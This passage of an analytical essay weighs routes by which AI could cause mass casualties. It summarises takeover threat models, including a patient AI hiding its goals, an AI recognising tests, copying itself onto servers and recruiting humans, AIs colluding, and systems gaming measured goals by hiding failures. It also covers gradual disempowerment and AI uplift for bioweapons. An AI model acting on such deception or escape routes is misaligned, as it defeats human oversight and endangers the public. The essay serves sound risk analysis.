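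All these workers would also run on servers that people could unplug. Karnofsky argues on Cold Takes that they would therefore need some property safe from shutdown, and could get it by winning over human allies, who would rent or buy it in their own names. They could also hide on a company's own machines while appearing to do its work. He admits that the details are speculative and relies more on a comparison: if hundreds of millions of highly skilled people on another planet were trying to bring down civilisation through the internet, nobody would find it reassuring that they had no bodies here.

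Doing any of this unnoticed would be hard. Banks, laboratories, data centres and governments all watch for suspicious activity, and Carlsmith says that developing or manufacturing anything ambitious can take infrastructure that is difficult to hide. Whether a system could break into computers would depend on the defences at the time, which AI will also have improved.

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Karnofsky says the best strategy for such an AI might be to do nothing. This is an extreme form of deceptive alignment, in which the AI behaves perfectly until people have put it in charge of so much that it no longer has to hide its goals.

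This answers the objection about secrecy well, but it concedes a lot to Thierry. The patient AI gets its power because people hand it over, so on the authority reading its rise belongs under G, not A. If people refused to delegate even to systems with spotless records, waiting would gain it no power.

Karnofsky considers a world in which people are that careful and let human-level AI use only a tiny part of the available computing power, and he thinks it is in many ways more dangerous. Borrowing an image from the researcher Carl Shulman, he compares the unused computing power to dry tinder. One AI that got free could copy itself onto a few machines, recruit a few people, earn money and grow, with little competition for server space. This scenario depends entirely on A, and so on whether a system can break out and stay hidden while it is still weak. Karnofsky thinks it could, because computer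 security is so poor. The scenario is his essay's most direct challenge to the bottleneck thesis, but it is also where the AI has the fewest resources and is most vulnerable to discovery.

### Turning power into physical effects

To kill people using money and stolen passwords, an AI system would have to act on the physical world, either through machines it can control remotely or through people. Carlsmith expects automated factories, vehicles, power grids and weapons to be much easier for an AI to take over than anything that needs human labour, and he thinks there will probably be many more of them by the time such systems exist. Until then, an AI would have to get people to work for it by paying, persuading, deceiving or threatening them.

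The strongest objection to the takeover argument may be that the system would depend on people. A data centre needs electricity, cooling and replacement parts. A factory that makes advanced chips costs billions of dollars and relies on mines, roads and thousands of specialists. An AI that killed the people who keep all this going would soon stop working. Proponents of the argument can reply that a strategic system would wait until robots could do the upkeep, or would keep enough people alive to do it.

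Even if an AI would need people to run power stations, that is a much stronger reason to doubt it would cause human extinction than to doubt it would kill a few thousand people. Societies have kept electricity running through wars and epidemics that killed millions, so an AI could cause mass casualties in one region and still rely on people elsewhere to run the power stations.

A system with this much power might also have no wish to kill. Carlsmith says that training might remove the most flagrant kinds of harm, such as direct attacks on people, from a system that still sought power in other ways. A system could also attack people without hating them, simply because they threatened its plans or competed with it for resources. In the model, h, the chance that a system with lethal authority causes mass deaths, therefore depends on what the system is willing to do as well as what it is able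 to do.

### Withstanding the human response

Carlsmith thinks AI systems that try to take power could fail. He finds it plausible that they will steal money, seize infrastructure and manipulate large numbers of people, and that humans will contain them each time. Laws and products would then change. People have held back technologies before. After well-known nuclear accidents, countries such as the United States cut back on nuclear power, perhaps more than they should have, and scientists have largely avoided human cloning.

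He also makes a less comforting comparison, with climate change. A scientist first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, and a consensus about climate change began to form in the 1980s, but the problem is still getting worse. Early failures of AI might likewise lead only to superficial repairs. If developers penalise a system for lying, it may learn to avoid only the lies they can detect. More capable systems might also produce fewer warnings, since they could better predict what people would catch. That would be easier for a system that could recognise a test. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) lists as one of the argument's preconditions that some systems will know they are AI and whether they are in training or in use.

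People would also have AI to help them respond. Karnofsky expects that the side with most of the resources will usually win, just as police usually prevail over criminals despite having to follow more rules. If well-behaved AI runs most of the economy, a rogue system starts with far fewer resources. The AI Futures Project objects that this defense fails if the defenders' AI is also misaligned. In one branch of its *AI 2027* scenario, the United States and China each rely on a misaligned AI for protection against the other, and the two systems make a deal with each other. Karnofsky might agree, since his Cold Takes post also says that a balance of power between companies gives little protection if their AIs all have reasons to cooperate against people. The strength of the defense therefore depends heavily on whether misalignment is an occasional defect or one that most systems share, and companies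 that train their models in similar ways may well end up with similar defects.

An AI system could cause mass casualties even if its attempt to take power failed. If it took over part of a country's infrastructure and lost control a week later, it could have killed thousands of people by then. A very strategic AI would be unlikely to attempt a takeover it expected to fail, so failed attempts may be most dangerous during an intermediate period, when systems are capable enough to do great harm but still bad at judging their chances of success.

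### Why ordinary security might not be enough

Narayanan and Kapoor's controls are meant to stop this chain of events when a system tries to gain power. The AI Futures Project expects these controls to fail against a superintelligence, but still values them while AI is close to human level because they give people time to find something better. In *AI 2027*, a mediocre control system helps humanity survive.

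To explain why the controls would fail later, the paper borrows a joke from the computer scientist James Mickens, who divides all security problems into Mossad (Israel's foreign intelligence service) and not-Mossad. A good password and some caution about strange emails will probably stop an ordinary criminal, but if Mossad wants someone's data badly enough, it will find a way to get it without the password.

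Ordinary computer security can assume that some tools, such as a spam filter, are certain to be on the defender's side, that attackers will spend less than a government would, and that hackers will never overturn the legal order that forbids hacking, however many escape arrest. Intelligence agencies can't assume any of this, so even one with excellent computer security still worries about whether its own staff are working for the enemy. The AI Futures Project thinks a superintelligence would call for the same concern with loyalty, and that the safest plan is to avoid making it an enemy in the first place.

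The comparison is persuasive about loyalty but less so about strength, because people gave Mossad its budget, trained staff, state backing and legal authority. An AI would have to acquire the equivalent before it became that kind of opponent, and Narayanan and Kapoor propose stopping it from doing so. Karnofsky's copies could supply the staff, but only if they could get computers to run on. Intelligence agencies also don't rely on loyalty alone. They apply least privilege by limiting what each employee can see.

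How long the controls would last depends largely on how fast AI moves beyond human level. Narayanan and Kapoor expect real-world constraints to limit that speed. A program can master chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades, because mistakes on the road are dangerous and developers could expand their tests only gradually. The AI Futures Project answers that teenagers learn to drive in a few months of occasional practice, so the delay reflects how inefficiently current AI learns from experience rather than a fixed limit. The comparison shows that faster learning is possible, but not that AI will achieve it soon. A commenter on the post suspected that teenagers have a head start because evolution has equipped them with the balance and coordination that such skills need.

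The AI Futures writers' point that human ability is not an upper limit for AI also leaves open how fast AI would exceed it. The same reader noted that human records tend to improve by smaller amounts each time. Carlsmith notes that even a very clever system may need more computing power, more data and time-consuming real-world experiments to improve itself.

### What the view recommends

Carlsmith says developers have to make the range of situations in which a system will not seek power against their wishes as wide as they can, and then use restrictions to keep the system within that range. Restrictions would be unnecessary if the range covered every possible situation, but safety depends entirely on them if it is narrow. Thierry relies almost entirely on restrictions. People who accept the takeover argument expect a capable enough system to get around them, so they want to widen the range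 before anyone builds such a system, or to prevent anyone from building it.

They differ on which of these is realistic. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue against building superintelligence at all under present conditions. The AI Futures Project favours international cooperation, transparency rules, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, and it discusses treaties under which the United States and China would both slow down. Karnofsky also thinks the risk can't become low without government policy, but he puts more hope in the period when AI is roughly as capable as people. He thinks relatively simple measures might be enough to get useful work out of such systems, and that even a few months of this work could amount to millions of person-years of research on making their successors safe.

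Alignment is hard to prove because a patient AI's record would be as clean as a safe system's. Karnofsky says this puts people who worry about alignment "in an almost impossible position". Researchers may find signs of deception inside a model, but he doubts that these would convince many people if the model had never done anything wrong. Until someone has a test that can tell a patient AI from a safe one, limits on capability are the only part of this advice that doesn't depend on trusting the system. Limits on authority are still worth having because they take away the easiest way for a patient system to gain power, even if they can't stop one that can break out.

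## The case that people will hand over authority anyway

Limits on authority only help if someone keeps them in place. Several writers accept Thierry's premise that the worst harm would come through delegation, but they doubt that any person, company or government can refuse to delegate. In the model's terms, they think G is large and that advice won't reduce it. The bottleneck thesis could then be correct that ending all grants of authority would remove most of the risk, but it would be useless as advice because nobody could end them.

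*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), by Andrew Critch and David Krueger, is a research agenda about how AI might cause human extinction. Critch and Krueger found that much of the existing safety research dealt with one person, or one well-organised institution, delegating to one AI system. The homeowner and her conservatory agent are one such case. They think such cases won't stay simple for long, because once one person can delegate effectively to a powerful system, outsiders will want a share of it, its makers will want to sell copies, and rival groups will want to build their own. Unlike the homeowner, a company with competitors has to consider what they will do as well as what is safe for itself.

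### Two companies that would both rather wait

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues expect companies that keep strict human oversight to fall behind those that cede control to AI, possibly until they can't compete at all. A human expert takes years to train, while a company can copy an AI for the price of the computing power. Employers also face minimum wages, safety rules and payroll taxes for people, and almost nothing comparable for AI.

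A simple game shows how this pressure can lead two companies to an outcome neither wants. Suppose two freight companies each earn 10 units of profit while their staff approve every decision an AI proposes. Either could save 1 unit in wages by letting its AI set prices and route lorries without approval. If only one does so, it also takes 3 units of profit from the other by quoting faster. But each company that delegates creates a 10% chance of a failure that would cost both companies 20 units, for example by blocking the ports they share. Each decision to delegate therefore gives both companies an expected loss of 2 units. The numbers are invented, and the table shows one company's profit for each combination of choices.

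| | Rival keeps review | Rival delegates |
|---|---|---|
| Company keeps review | 10 | 5 |
| Company delegates | 12 | 7 |

Delegating raises the company's profit from 10 to 12 if the rival keeps its reviewers, and from 5 to 7 if the rival delegates, so it is the better choice either way. The rival faces the same payoffs, so both companies delegate and earn 7 each, even though both managers understand the danger and would have preferred that both keep review and earn 10.

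Each company that delegates saves b in wages and does expected damage d to both companies, including itself. If only one delegates, it also takes s in business from the other. A company gains by delegating, whatever the other does, if b + s is greater than d, but both end up worse off than if neither had delegated if 2d is greater than b. With b = 1 and s = 3, both conditions hold, and the companies are trapped, for any d between 0.5 and 4. If d were 5, neither company would delegate, even if the other did. So a manager who believes that her AI could ruin her own company has reason enough to hold back. The problem is damage that is serious but spread widely. Deaths among the public don't count in the table unless a court or regulator makes the company pay for them.

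Real companies compete repeatedly, so they might agree to keep human review and punish whoever breaks the agreement. This can work when companies can easily see what their rivals are doing, as they can with prices. But it's hard for a company to tell whether a rival's staff read what they approve.

The same table fits two armies if we replace profit with security and lost business with lost battles. Kulveit and colleagues expect states that rely on people for defence to be at a disadvantage against states that give AI more power, and they think the advantage of moving first makes early adoption especially tempting. The table could also fit two AI developers. Critch and Krueger describe a race in which both teams know how hard it is to make their systems safe but still move resources from safety to capability to win.

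### How review turns into a formality

A company can lose control of its decisions without changing its rules. Suppose one of the freight companies keeps its reviewers. If the AI proposes 200 decisions a day, a clerk who works eight hours has 144 seconds for each. If it proposes 20,000, she has about a second and a half. Company policy still requires human approval, but the clerk no longer decides anything. Kulveit and colleagues think people may be unable to oversee AI labour closely because there will be too much of it, and it will be too fast and too complex to follow. The company could use a second AI to check the first, but then the clerk would be approving the second AI's opinion.

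Her successor may also know less than she does. When companies expect AI to take over a task, they have less reason to train people for it, and young people have less reason to learn it, so the skill can decline before the AI is ready. In his talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano says the most likely dangerous scenarios involve a world in which very few humans understand the most important domains.

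People who can't follow the decisions can still check the results, but only those that are easy to measure. *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) argues that machine learning will make it much easier to achieve measurable goals than the goals people actually care about. For example, a police force could use AI to reduce complaints and increase the public's reported sense of security. At first this might mean better policing. Later, the most effective methods might be hiding failures and suppressing complaints, which would still produce excellent figures. Christiano expects people to notice such problems and choose better measures for a while, until this also becomes too complicated for them.

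This complicates the authority reading of the bottleneck thesis. An investigator who compared the freight AI's mandate with its log would find no violation, because a human approved every entry. In the model, authority that people surrender through habit falls under A. But the company could have prevented that surrender by limiting the number of decisions, which looks more like a choice about G. Either way, there was no single moment when anyone considered handing over control and could have refused.

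### Why it is hard to take authority back

Christiano told the podcast AXRP (2021) that once people have delegated their work to something like 100 billion AI employees, "the ship has sailed". People would have no other way of getting the work done, and the AI workforce could stop anyone who tried to dismiss it. Even if every AI is obedient, having no other way to do the work is enough to cause trouble. A freight company that has laid off its dispatchers can't return to human review within a week, and a whole country of such companies would need more than a year.

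Governments may also come to depend on AI for revenue. States today need their citizens to work, pay taxes and serve in the army, and Kulveit and colleagues think this need does more than elections to keep governments responsive. They compare a state that lives on taxes from AI profits to states that live on oil revenue, which can more easily ignore their people. If the state shared out the profits to replace lost wages, citizens would depend on it for income when it no longer needed their work or taxes.

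It may also be unclear who should act. Critch and Krueger imagine one group that deploys a powerful system lacking a key ability, and a second group that publishes an algorithm that happens to supply it. The system learns about the algorithm, uses it and becomes unstoppable, although neither group built an unstoppable system or decided to release one.

People have nevertheless coordinated on technology before. Critch and Krueger cite the Montreal Protocol, the treaty against chemicals that damage the ozone layer, which countries signed in 1987, only 14 years after scientists discovered the damage. They also give counterexamples. In the stock market "flash crash" of May 2010, competing firms' trading programs interacted in ways that caused sudden turmoil. In the First World War, generals used tactics that had not caught up with machine guns and gas. Critch and Krueger don't predict which pattern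 AI will follow. The ozone treaty is the more hopeful comparison but probably not the closer one, because it dealt with one group of chemicals, while delegating to AI can save money in almost any business.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) objects that accounts of gradual decline leave out resistance. He says Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes matters worse, as if societies would slide towards catastrophe without serious opposition. People respond to what they expect as well as to what has happened, just as a rumour can start a run on a sound bank. They might strike, riot or vote AI out of some jobs long before it could do them. Jedlička borrows the historian Roland's image of technology as opening a door that people can choose whether to go through.

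This is a good reason to doubt that the slide is inevitable, and Kulveit and colleagues, whom he criticises, partly agree, since they say it is still possible to intervene. But it is a weaker reason to expect a safe result. Christiano includes populist movements for reform and states that "really put on the brakes", but he thinks the movements would be badly directed and the states would fall behind economically and militarily. Jedlička himself thinks resistance could lead to major social conflict, which could also kill people.

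### Does a gradual loss of control kill people?

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes two ways AI could destroy civilisation. Under the decisive hypothesis, the cause is an abrupt event, such as a superintelligent system seizing control. Kasirzadeh develops the accumulative hypothesis, in which many less severe disruptions weaken society over a long time until a shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover.

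Her scenario is set in 2035. Fake videos have made it almost impossible to tell what is true, constant surveillance has destroyed trust, and AI trading has made markets unstable. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. The blackouts cause economic crashes and riots, distrust prevents governments from restoring order, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. She considers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without humanity dying out, and replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as COVID-19 showed.

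That objection hardly matters for mass casualties, because blackouts on three continents would probably kill thousands of people well before anyone could tell whether civilisation would recover. But the scenario is less relevant to delegation, because its deadliest step is an attack and Kasirzadeh doesn't specify who launches it. If criminals or a government did, withholding authority from AI would not have stopped them, though it might have left a grid that people could restart by hand. Accumulative risk overlaps with gradual disempowerment but differs from it, because a society can become fragile without handing over control.

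Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever while their share of income and decisions shrinks towards zero. This would be an enormous loss, but it would not necessarily kill anyone. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs in what looks like a wealthy economy, because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) presents a similar sequence as a flowchart, from AI displacing human labour to people being unable to afford to survive.

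Such deaths would not necessarily count as mass casualties in the sense used here. If food became slightly less affordable every year for twenty years, large numbers of people could die without any single event or campaign killing them. The outcome would also depend on politics, since a rich economy could easily feed people without work if someone with power wanted it to.

Replacing soldiers and police with AI is a more direct route from lost influence to mass death. Even a dictator needs people to carry out his orders, and Kulveit and colleagues point out that those people can refuse, or stand aside while others overthrow him. Automated forces would weaken that protection, because a government that wanted to massacre part of its population would no longer need thousands of willing participants. Making the AI obedient would not prevent such a massacre, since the AI could be following the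 government's orders.

Some writers expect extinction. Critch and Krueger describe autonomous companies that take over mining, manufacturing and transport until they can sustain an economy without people. Humans would then have nothing to trade for their own protection. Machines can work without breathable air or drinking water, so the companies could pollute the planet or use up its resources until people could no longer live on it, unless they agreed to protect people anyway. In a 2024 post that Kulveit and colleagues quote, Critch put the chance of extinction through this kind of gradual handover at 50%, on top of other dangers from AI. He placed four fifths of that chance between 2030 and 2040, with the last people dying between 2040 and 2050. This is a personal estimate, and it requires nearly every industry that supports a machine economy to run without human labour very soon.

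Christiano describes two parts to this story, going out "with a whimper" and "with a bang". In the first, people lose the ability to steer society even as the metrics they chose keep improving. In the second, some AI systems seek influence for its own sake. Like Karnofsky's patient AI, they behave well until a war, natural disaster or cyberattack sets off a chain of failures that humans can't stop. Military leaders might then give orders that nobody carries out.

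In the comments under *What failure looks like*, Carl Shulman complained that this wording led readers to imagine a future without robot armies, citing a Vox article that described the result as human irrelevance. Christiano agreed that he had understated the destruction in the second part, but he defended his account of the first. He thinks developers can probably train systems to avoid anything as obvious as killing people, so the loss of control in that part would not look violent at the time. He also said that his median expectation was that people would solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

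If he is right, the main danger of handing over authority comes later. A failure of automated heating or freight is an inconvenience while trained staff can take over, but it could be deadly once they have gone. In the model, widespread delegation would then raise h as well as G, because the same fault would kill more people.

### Who sets the pace

All this would matter less if people were handing over authority very slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor think they are, at least where mistakes can do serious harm. They compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to predict what individuals will do or what will happen to them, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime or whether a child is at risk of maltreatment. Most still relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods. Narayanan and Kapoor see safety as a major reason. For example, Epic's tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening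 reaction to infection, seemed accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases when hospitals used it. Regulators also slow adoption, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect this to continue in high-stakes work.

The AI Futures Project answers that these examples come from the most cautious adopters, but the most aggressive ones will set the pace. A hospital may spend months deciding whether to buy a sepsis tool while its doctors consult a chatbot without asking anyone. In a survey that was a year old when the project replied in 2025, 76% of doctors said they had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Another survey found that the share of legal professionals using AI had risen from 19% to 79% in a year. After an update, the chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler." Its owners took it down briefly and then restored it, and millions of people kept asking it factual questions.

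The freight game suggests where each side is likely to be right. If a company that delegates takes no business from its rivals (s = 0), delegating changes its profit by 1 − 2 = −1, so neither company does it. Courts and child protection agencies are close to this case, because they don't lose cases to other counties that produce risk scores faster. Traders, software companies and armies, however, can lose a great deal to a faster rival. So although the 50 applications are good evidence about public services, they are poor evidence about the fields where the pressure to delegate is strongest.

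Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study finding that 40% of US adults used generative AI (the kind that writes text or makes images) in August 2024, but that it was used for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. The AI Futures Project expects those hours to rise quickly and doubts that hours are the right measure, since one short session can settle an important decision.

The armed forces are also buying AI. The AI Futures Project reports that the US Defense Department signed $800 million in contracts with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI in 2025. It counts the armed forces, politicians and AI companies among the adopters that matter most. It also cites a survey in which 51% of government employees said they used AI at least several times a week.

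Together, these figures support the claim that people are adopting AI quickly, but none of them measures how much executive authority people are giving it. The doctors used AI as an adviser, and as far as we can tell from the survey, so did the officials. The Defense Department's contracts measure spending, and the share of work hours measures use.

Kulveit and colleagues propose measures that would come closer to tracking how much authority AI holds, such as the fraction of major corporate decisions made primarily by AI systems and the amount of money AI spends without supervision. Even these could miss authority that AI has in practice but was never formally given. When the US government announced new tariffs in 2025, journalists noticed that several popular chatbots, asked how to set tariffs, suggested a formula similar to the government's. The government denied using AI. If an official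 had copied the formula from a chatbot, a list of decisions delegated to AI would still have counted that one as human.

### Rules that bind every competitor

A rule that applies to both freight companies can remove the incentive to delegate. If a regulator charged 3 units to any company that delegated, delegating against a cautious rival would earn 9 instead of 12, less than the 10 from keeping review. Against a rival that also delegated, it would earn 4 instead of 7, less than the 5 from keeping review. Both companies would keep review, so neither would pay the charge. Thierry's advice may therefore work as a law even if it fails as an appeal to individual managers.

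Kulveit and colleagues favour laws of this kind, such as compulsory human oversight of critical decisions, limits on what AI may own, and taxes on AI revenue to help pay for human participation. They expect these laws to be mostly stopgaps, because the more profit a rule costs companies, the harder companies will try to get around it. A requirement for human approval would be especially easy to satisfy on paper, since a company could have a clerk approve each decision in a second and a half. A limit on how many decisions one person may approve in a day would be harder to evade.

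The charge also has to apply to every competitor. If a foreign rival is exempt, it will delegate, and the company at home can either keep review and earn 5 or delegate, pay the charge and earn 4. Its government will then be told, correctly, that the law is destroying the industry. Countries could agree on a common charge, but they would have to check each other's compliance. This is hardest for armies, which have the most to lose by being slower and the most reason to keep their systems secret.

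## The case that AI needs no authority because people do the harm

Even if every country enforced rules that stopped AI systems from acting without a person's approval, someone who wanted to kill thousands of people could still ask an AI for help and then carry out the attack himself. Several writers think this is how AI is most likely to contribute to a mass killing. The philosopher Michael Huemer defends a version of this view in the journal *AI and Society*. Michael Nielsen argues in *ASI existential risk* that the fundamental danger of artificial superintelligence is the power it will confer and how much easier it will make dangerous technologies to develop. He thinks many people wrongly dismiss the whole risk because they find a rogue AI implausible. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, draw a similar conclusion from the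 history of technology, that the greatest risks come from the people who control it.

Thierry's main safeguard is a person who is horrified by the AI's plan and refuses. It fails here because the person is an attacker who asked for the plan and welcomes it, so any refusal has to come from the AI.

The limited public record fits this view. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* finds no public evidence that an AI agent has ever started a biological weapons project by itself, bought materials for one or released a pathogen. People have come somewhat closer. Céline Gounder's *Anthropic report* (2026) describes five cases, which Anthropic disclosed in September 2026, in which scientists used its Claude chatbot for research that could have supported biological weapons. Anthropic blocked them. Such research is still far from producing a weapon, and much legitimate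 research would fit the same description.

The earlier model put this risk in a separate term, U. Suppose n groups make a serious attempt over the period, each has a chance p of causing mass casualties without AI, and AI multiplies that chance by r. As long as the result is small,

U ≈ n · p · r

A ban on executive authority changes none of the three. An attacker might want an agent to run parts of the project without review, but he is very unlikely to follow Thierry's advice about that.

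### Who counts as the cause

A defender of the bottleneck thesis can answer that these deaths are murders. A person chose the victims and carried out the attack, and the AI did no more than a reference library might have. The thesis is about deaths that AI causes, so deaths that people cause with AI's help don't count against it.

This is consistent if the defender always holds that whoever made the last decision caused the deaths. By that rule, the faked missile attack in Thierry's article becomes a human-caused disaster because the leaders chose to retaliate, and so does any failure that the freight clerk approved in her second and a half. An AI causes deaths only when it makes the last decision itself, which requires authority that somebody gave it or that it got some other way. The thesis then claims only that G is larger than A, and a person could accept that while still expecting AI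 to help kill a great many people.

The other common test is whether the harm would have happened without the AI. If a burglar pays a locksmith to open a door, the burglar is to blame for the theft, but the theft happened because of the locksmith only if the burglar couldn't have got in otherwise. Similarly, among attacks that succeed with an AI's help, the share that would have failed without it is (r − 1)/r. If r is 1, the share is zero, even if the attacker consulted a chatbot every day. If r is 1.4, it is about 29%, and if r is 4, it is 75%.

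So whether the AI "caused" the deaths matters a good deal to a court, which has to decide whom to punish, but very little to anyone trying to prevent them. A government deciding whether to restrict a model needs an estimate of r, and knowing that the attacker would be to blame doesn't help it decide.

### How much AI helps a beginner

The best evidence on r for beginners comes from a randomised trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026). Its 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little or no experience of laboratory biology. Between June and August 2025 they attended up to 39 four-hour sessions in an equipped laboratory. One group of 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked. The other 77 had the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers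 switched off. Everyone worked alone, using a harmless virus, on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. They got safety training but no instruction in technique. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

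Nine successes are too few to show that AI doesn't help. The ratio of the AI group's success rate to the other group's was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter and with AI more than doubling it. Two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but the tasks turned out to be much harder. They calculate that if AI had really doubled the odds of success, a trial of this size would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it.

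Hong and colleagues later combined all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success at a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI probably helped a little, but it may not have helped at all, and it is unlikely to have multiplied the chance of success by more than about 2.6. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing disappointing numbers, so it deserves less trust than the one they registered in advance, but other results also suggest that AI helped. People with AI got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked, and 69% of them kept cells growing, compared with 55% of those without it.

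Results for biology tasks done on a computer are very different. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that beginners with AI were about four times as accurate as beginners with only the internet. Beginners with AI also beat experts on three of the four task sets that had an expert comparison. The AI models often did even better on their own, which suggests that the beginners' involvement lowered accuracy.

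One explanation for the gap is that laboratory work depends on hands-on skill, which no chatbot can supply. Both groups in the laboratory trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource. But the models also often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and beginners couldn't tell. Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks* reports that SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the research institute RAND analysed the participants' conversations and also found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice.

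This makes the trial's age more important, because better models can correct bad advice. A result from 2025 would probably still hold if poor manual skill were the only obstacle. The participants started with models such as Claude Opus 4 and o3, and several generations have appeared since. OpenAI now tests how much of a simulated laboratory workflow its model can carry out alone (Turner, 2026, *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*). Hong and colleagues caution against using their results to estimate the worst case.

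### How much AI helps people who already know a lot

Anthropic sorts its models by two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people who have basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use known weapons capable of catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the scarce, world-leading expertise that is now the main barrier to developing new ones. Both thresholds measure how much a model can help people, so a model with no authority could cross either.

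In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities, mainly as a precaution, because it says it is hard to be sure whether a model has them. It concludes that Mythos 5 does not cross CB-2, but calls this judgment much less clear than before. It thinks the model can probably speed up well-resourced expert teams working on new biological weapons and "materially increase their chances of success". Anthropic classified Claude Opus 5 the same way in July and Claude Mythos 5.1 in September.

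Some of the strongest evidence comes from a harmless planning exercise. For the June card, six biologists, each paired with an expert in using AI, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Two of the three teams with a general biologist beat all three teams with a specialist, so the AI seemed to cancel out the specialists' advantage. When Anthropic ran a similar exercise with five teams for the September card, the specialists did slightly better, but the graders couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of team apart. With so few teams, the rankings could easily be due to luck. Every team also had the AI, so the exercises don't show how well anyone would have done without it.

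Anthropic ran one comparison with a control group, in which seven chemists planned with Mythos 5 and three with only the internet. Anthropic reports significant uplift, but the control group was very small, and the plans still had practical obstacles that the model couldn't solve. In a separate biological exercise, none of five teams produced a plan without critical gaps. Both exercises involved only planning, whereas the beginners' trial involved laboratory work. Nobody has publicly shown how much a 2026 model helps an expert team do the physical work, and nobody is likely to test this on a real weapon.

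In both kinds of evidence, the models present mistakes confidently, and only users who know the field notice. In the September card, Anthropic observes that users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors, while others carried them forward. This suggests that current AI may be more useful to experts than to beginners, at least for difficult work.

That would matter a great deal for U. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten beginners make an attempt in a decade, each with a 0.1% chance of success without AI. Their combined chance is about 1%, and multiplying it by 1.4 adds 0.4 percentage points. Suppose two well-resourced teams also try, each with a 5% chance. Their combined chance is about 10%, so an AI that improves their chances by only a fifth adds about two points. So even a perfect trial on beginners would not measure what may be the larger part of the added risk.

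Anthropic's upper threshold is also open to dispute. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records that the company's policy once described CB-2 in terms of assisting "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" and now requires the model to substitute for world-leading specialists. Anthropic calls the change a clarification, but a model that materially improves expert teams' chances seems to fit the old description better than the new one. Outsiders also have trouble checking Anthropic's judgment, since much of it depends on expert panels. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an assessment of the public evidence, highlights this dependence on human-intensive evaluations.

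### What else stands in an attacker's way

Even with a very helpful AI, people would still have to do most of the work. War on the Rocks' *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* argues that AI will not let anyone manufacture a virus without access to vital parts of the biology supply chain. The trial by Hong and colleagues did not test this obstacle, because participants were given a full laboratory. Some of the tasks were also simplified, yet only nine of the 153 participants completed the core sequence in eight weeks. A real attempt by a beginner would be harder than the trial in nearly every respect, although the beginner might have more than eight weeks.

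Lack of intent is another limit, and probably an underrated one. Very few people want to kill thousands of strangers, and very few have the training to try, so hardly anyone has both. AI could weaken this protection by making the training less necessary, which would raise n as well as r. States are the exception, because they can hire trained people. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain active offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. Those programmes exist without AI, so mostly the states' own restraint and fear of retaliation keep them from killing people.

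An attacker also has to go undetected by suppliers, colleagues and the police for months. Using a commercial chatbot adds to the risk of detection, since the company can examine the conversations. According to War on the Rocks, the users in the five cases that Anthropic disclosed hid which country they were in. If an attacker downloads a model and runs it on his own machine, no company can examine the conversations.

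### What the view recommends

Withholding authority from AI doesn't stop people from using it to do harm, so those who worry about this want other barriers, beginning with the models. Claude Fable 5 is the version of Mythos 5 that Anthropic released to the public with safeguards. A smaller AI system, called a classifier, checks each exchange and passes the request to a less capable model if it detects dangerous biology. The check has to happen in seconds, so no human approves it. This safeguard therefore depends on giving an AI a little of the executive authority that Thierry wants to withhold.

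Blocking dangerous biology questions can also hinder legitimate research. A vaccine researcher and an attacker may need to grow the same pathogen, and a careful attacker will describe his work as ordinary research. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, including harmless ones. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that an update had reduced this blocking by about 85%, though the model still wouldn't help with much professional biology.

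Safeguards can also change after release. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes regular tests with 542 biology prompts on models from ten developers. Most results stayed flat over a month, but one Anthropic model went from answering about 37% of the harmless questions to 57%. That change was welcome, but a similar shift on the dangerous questions would go unnoticed if companies tested only at launch. Safeguards of this kind may not help at all against a government. In the June card, Anthropic says that a determined, well-resourced state could have a significant chance of obtaining the unprotected model, for example by stealing it, though the company doesn't think such states are making this a priority.

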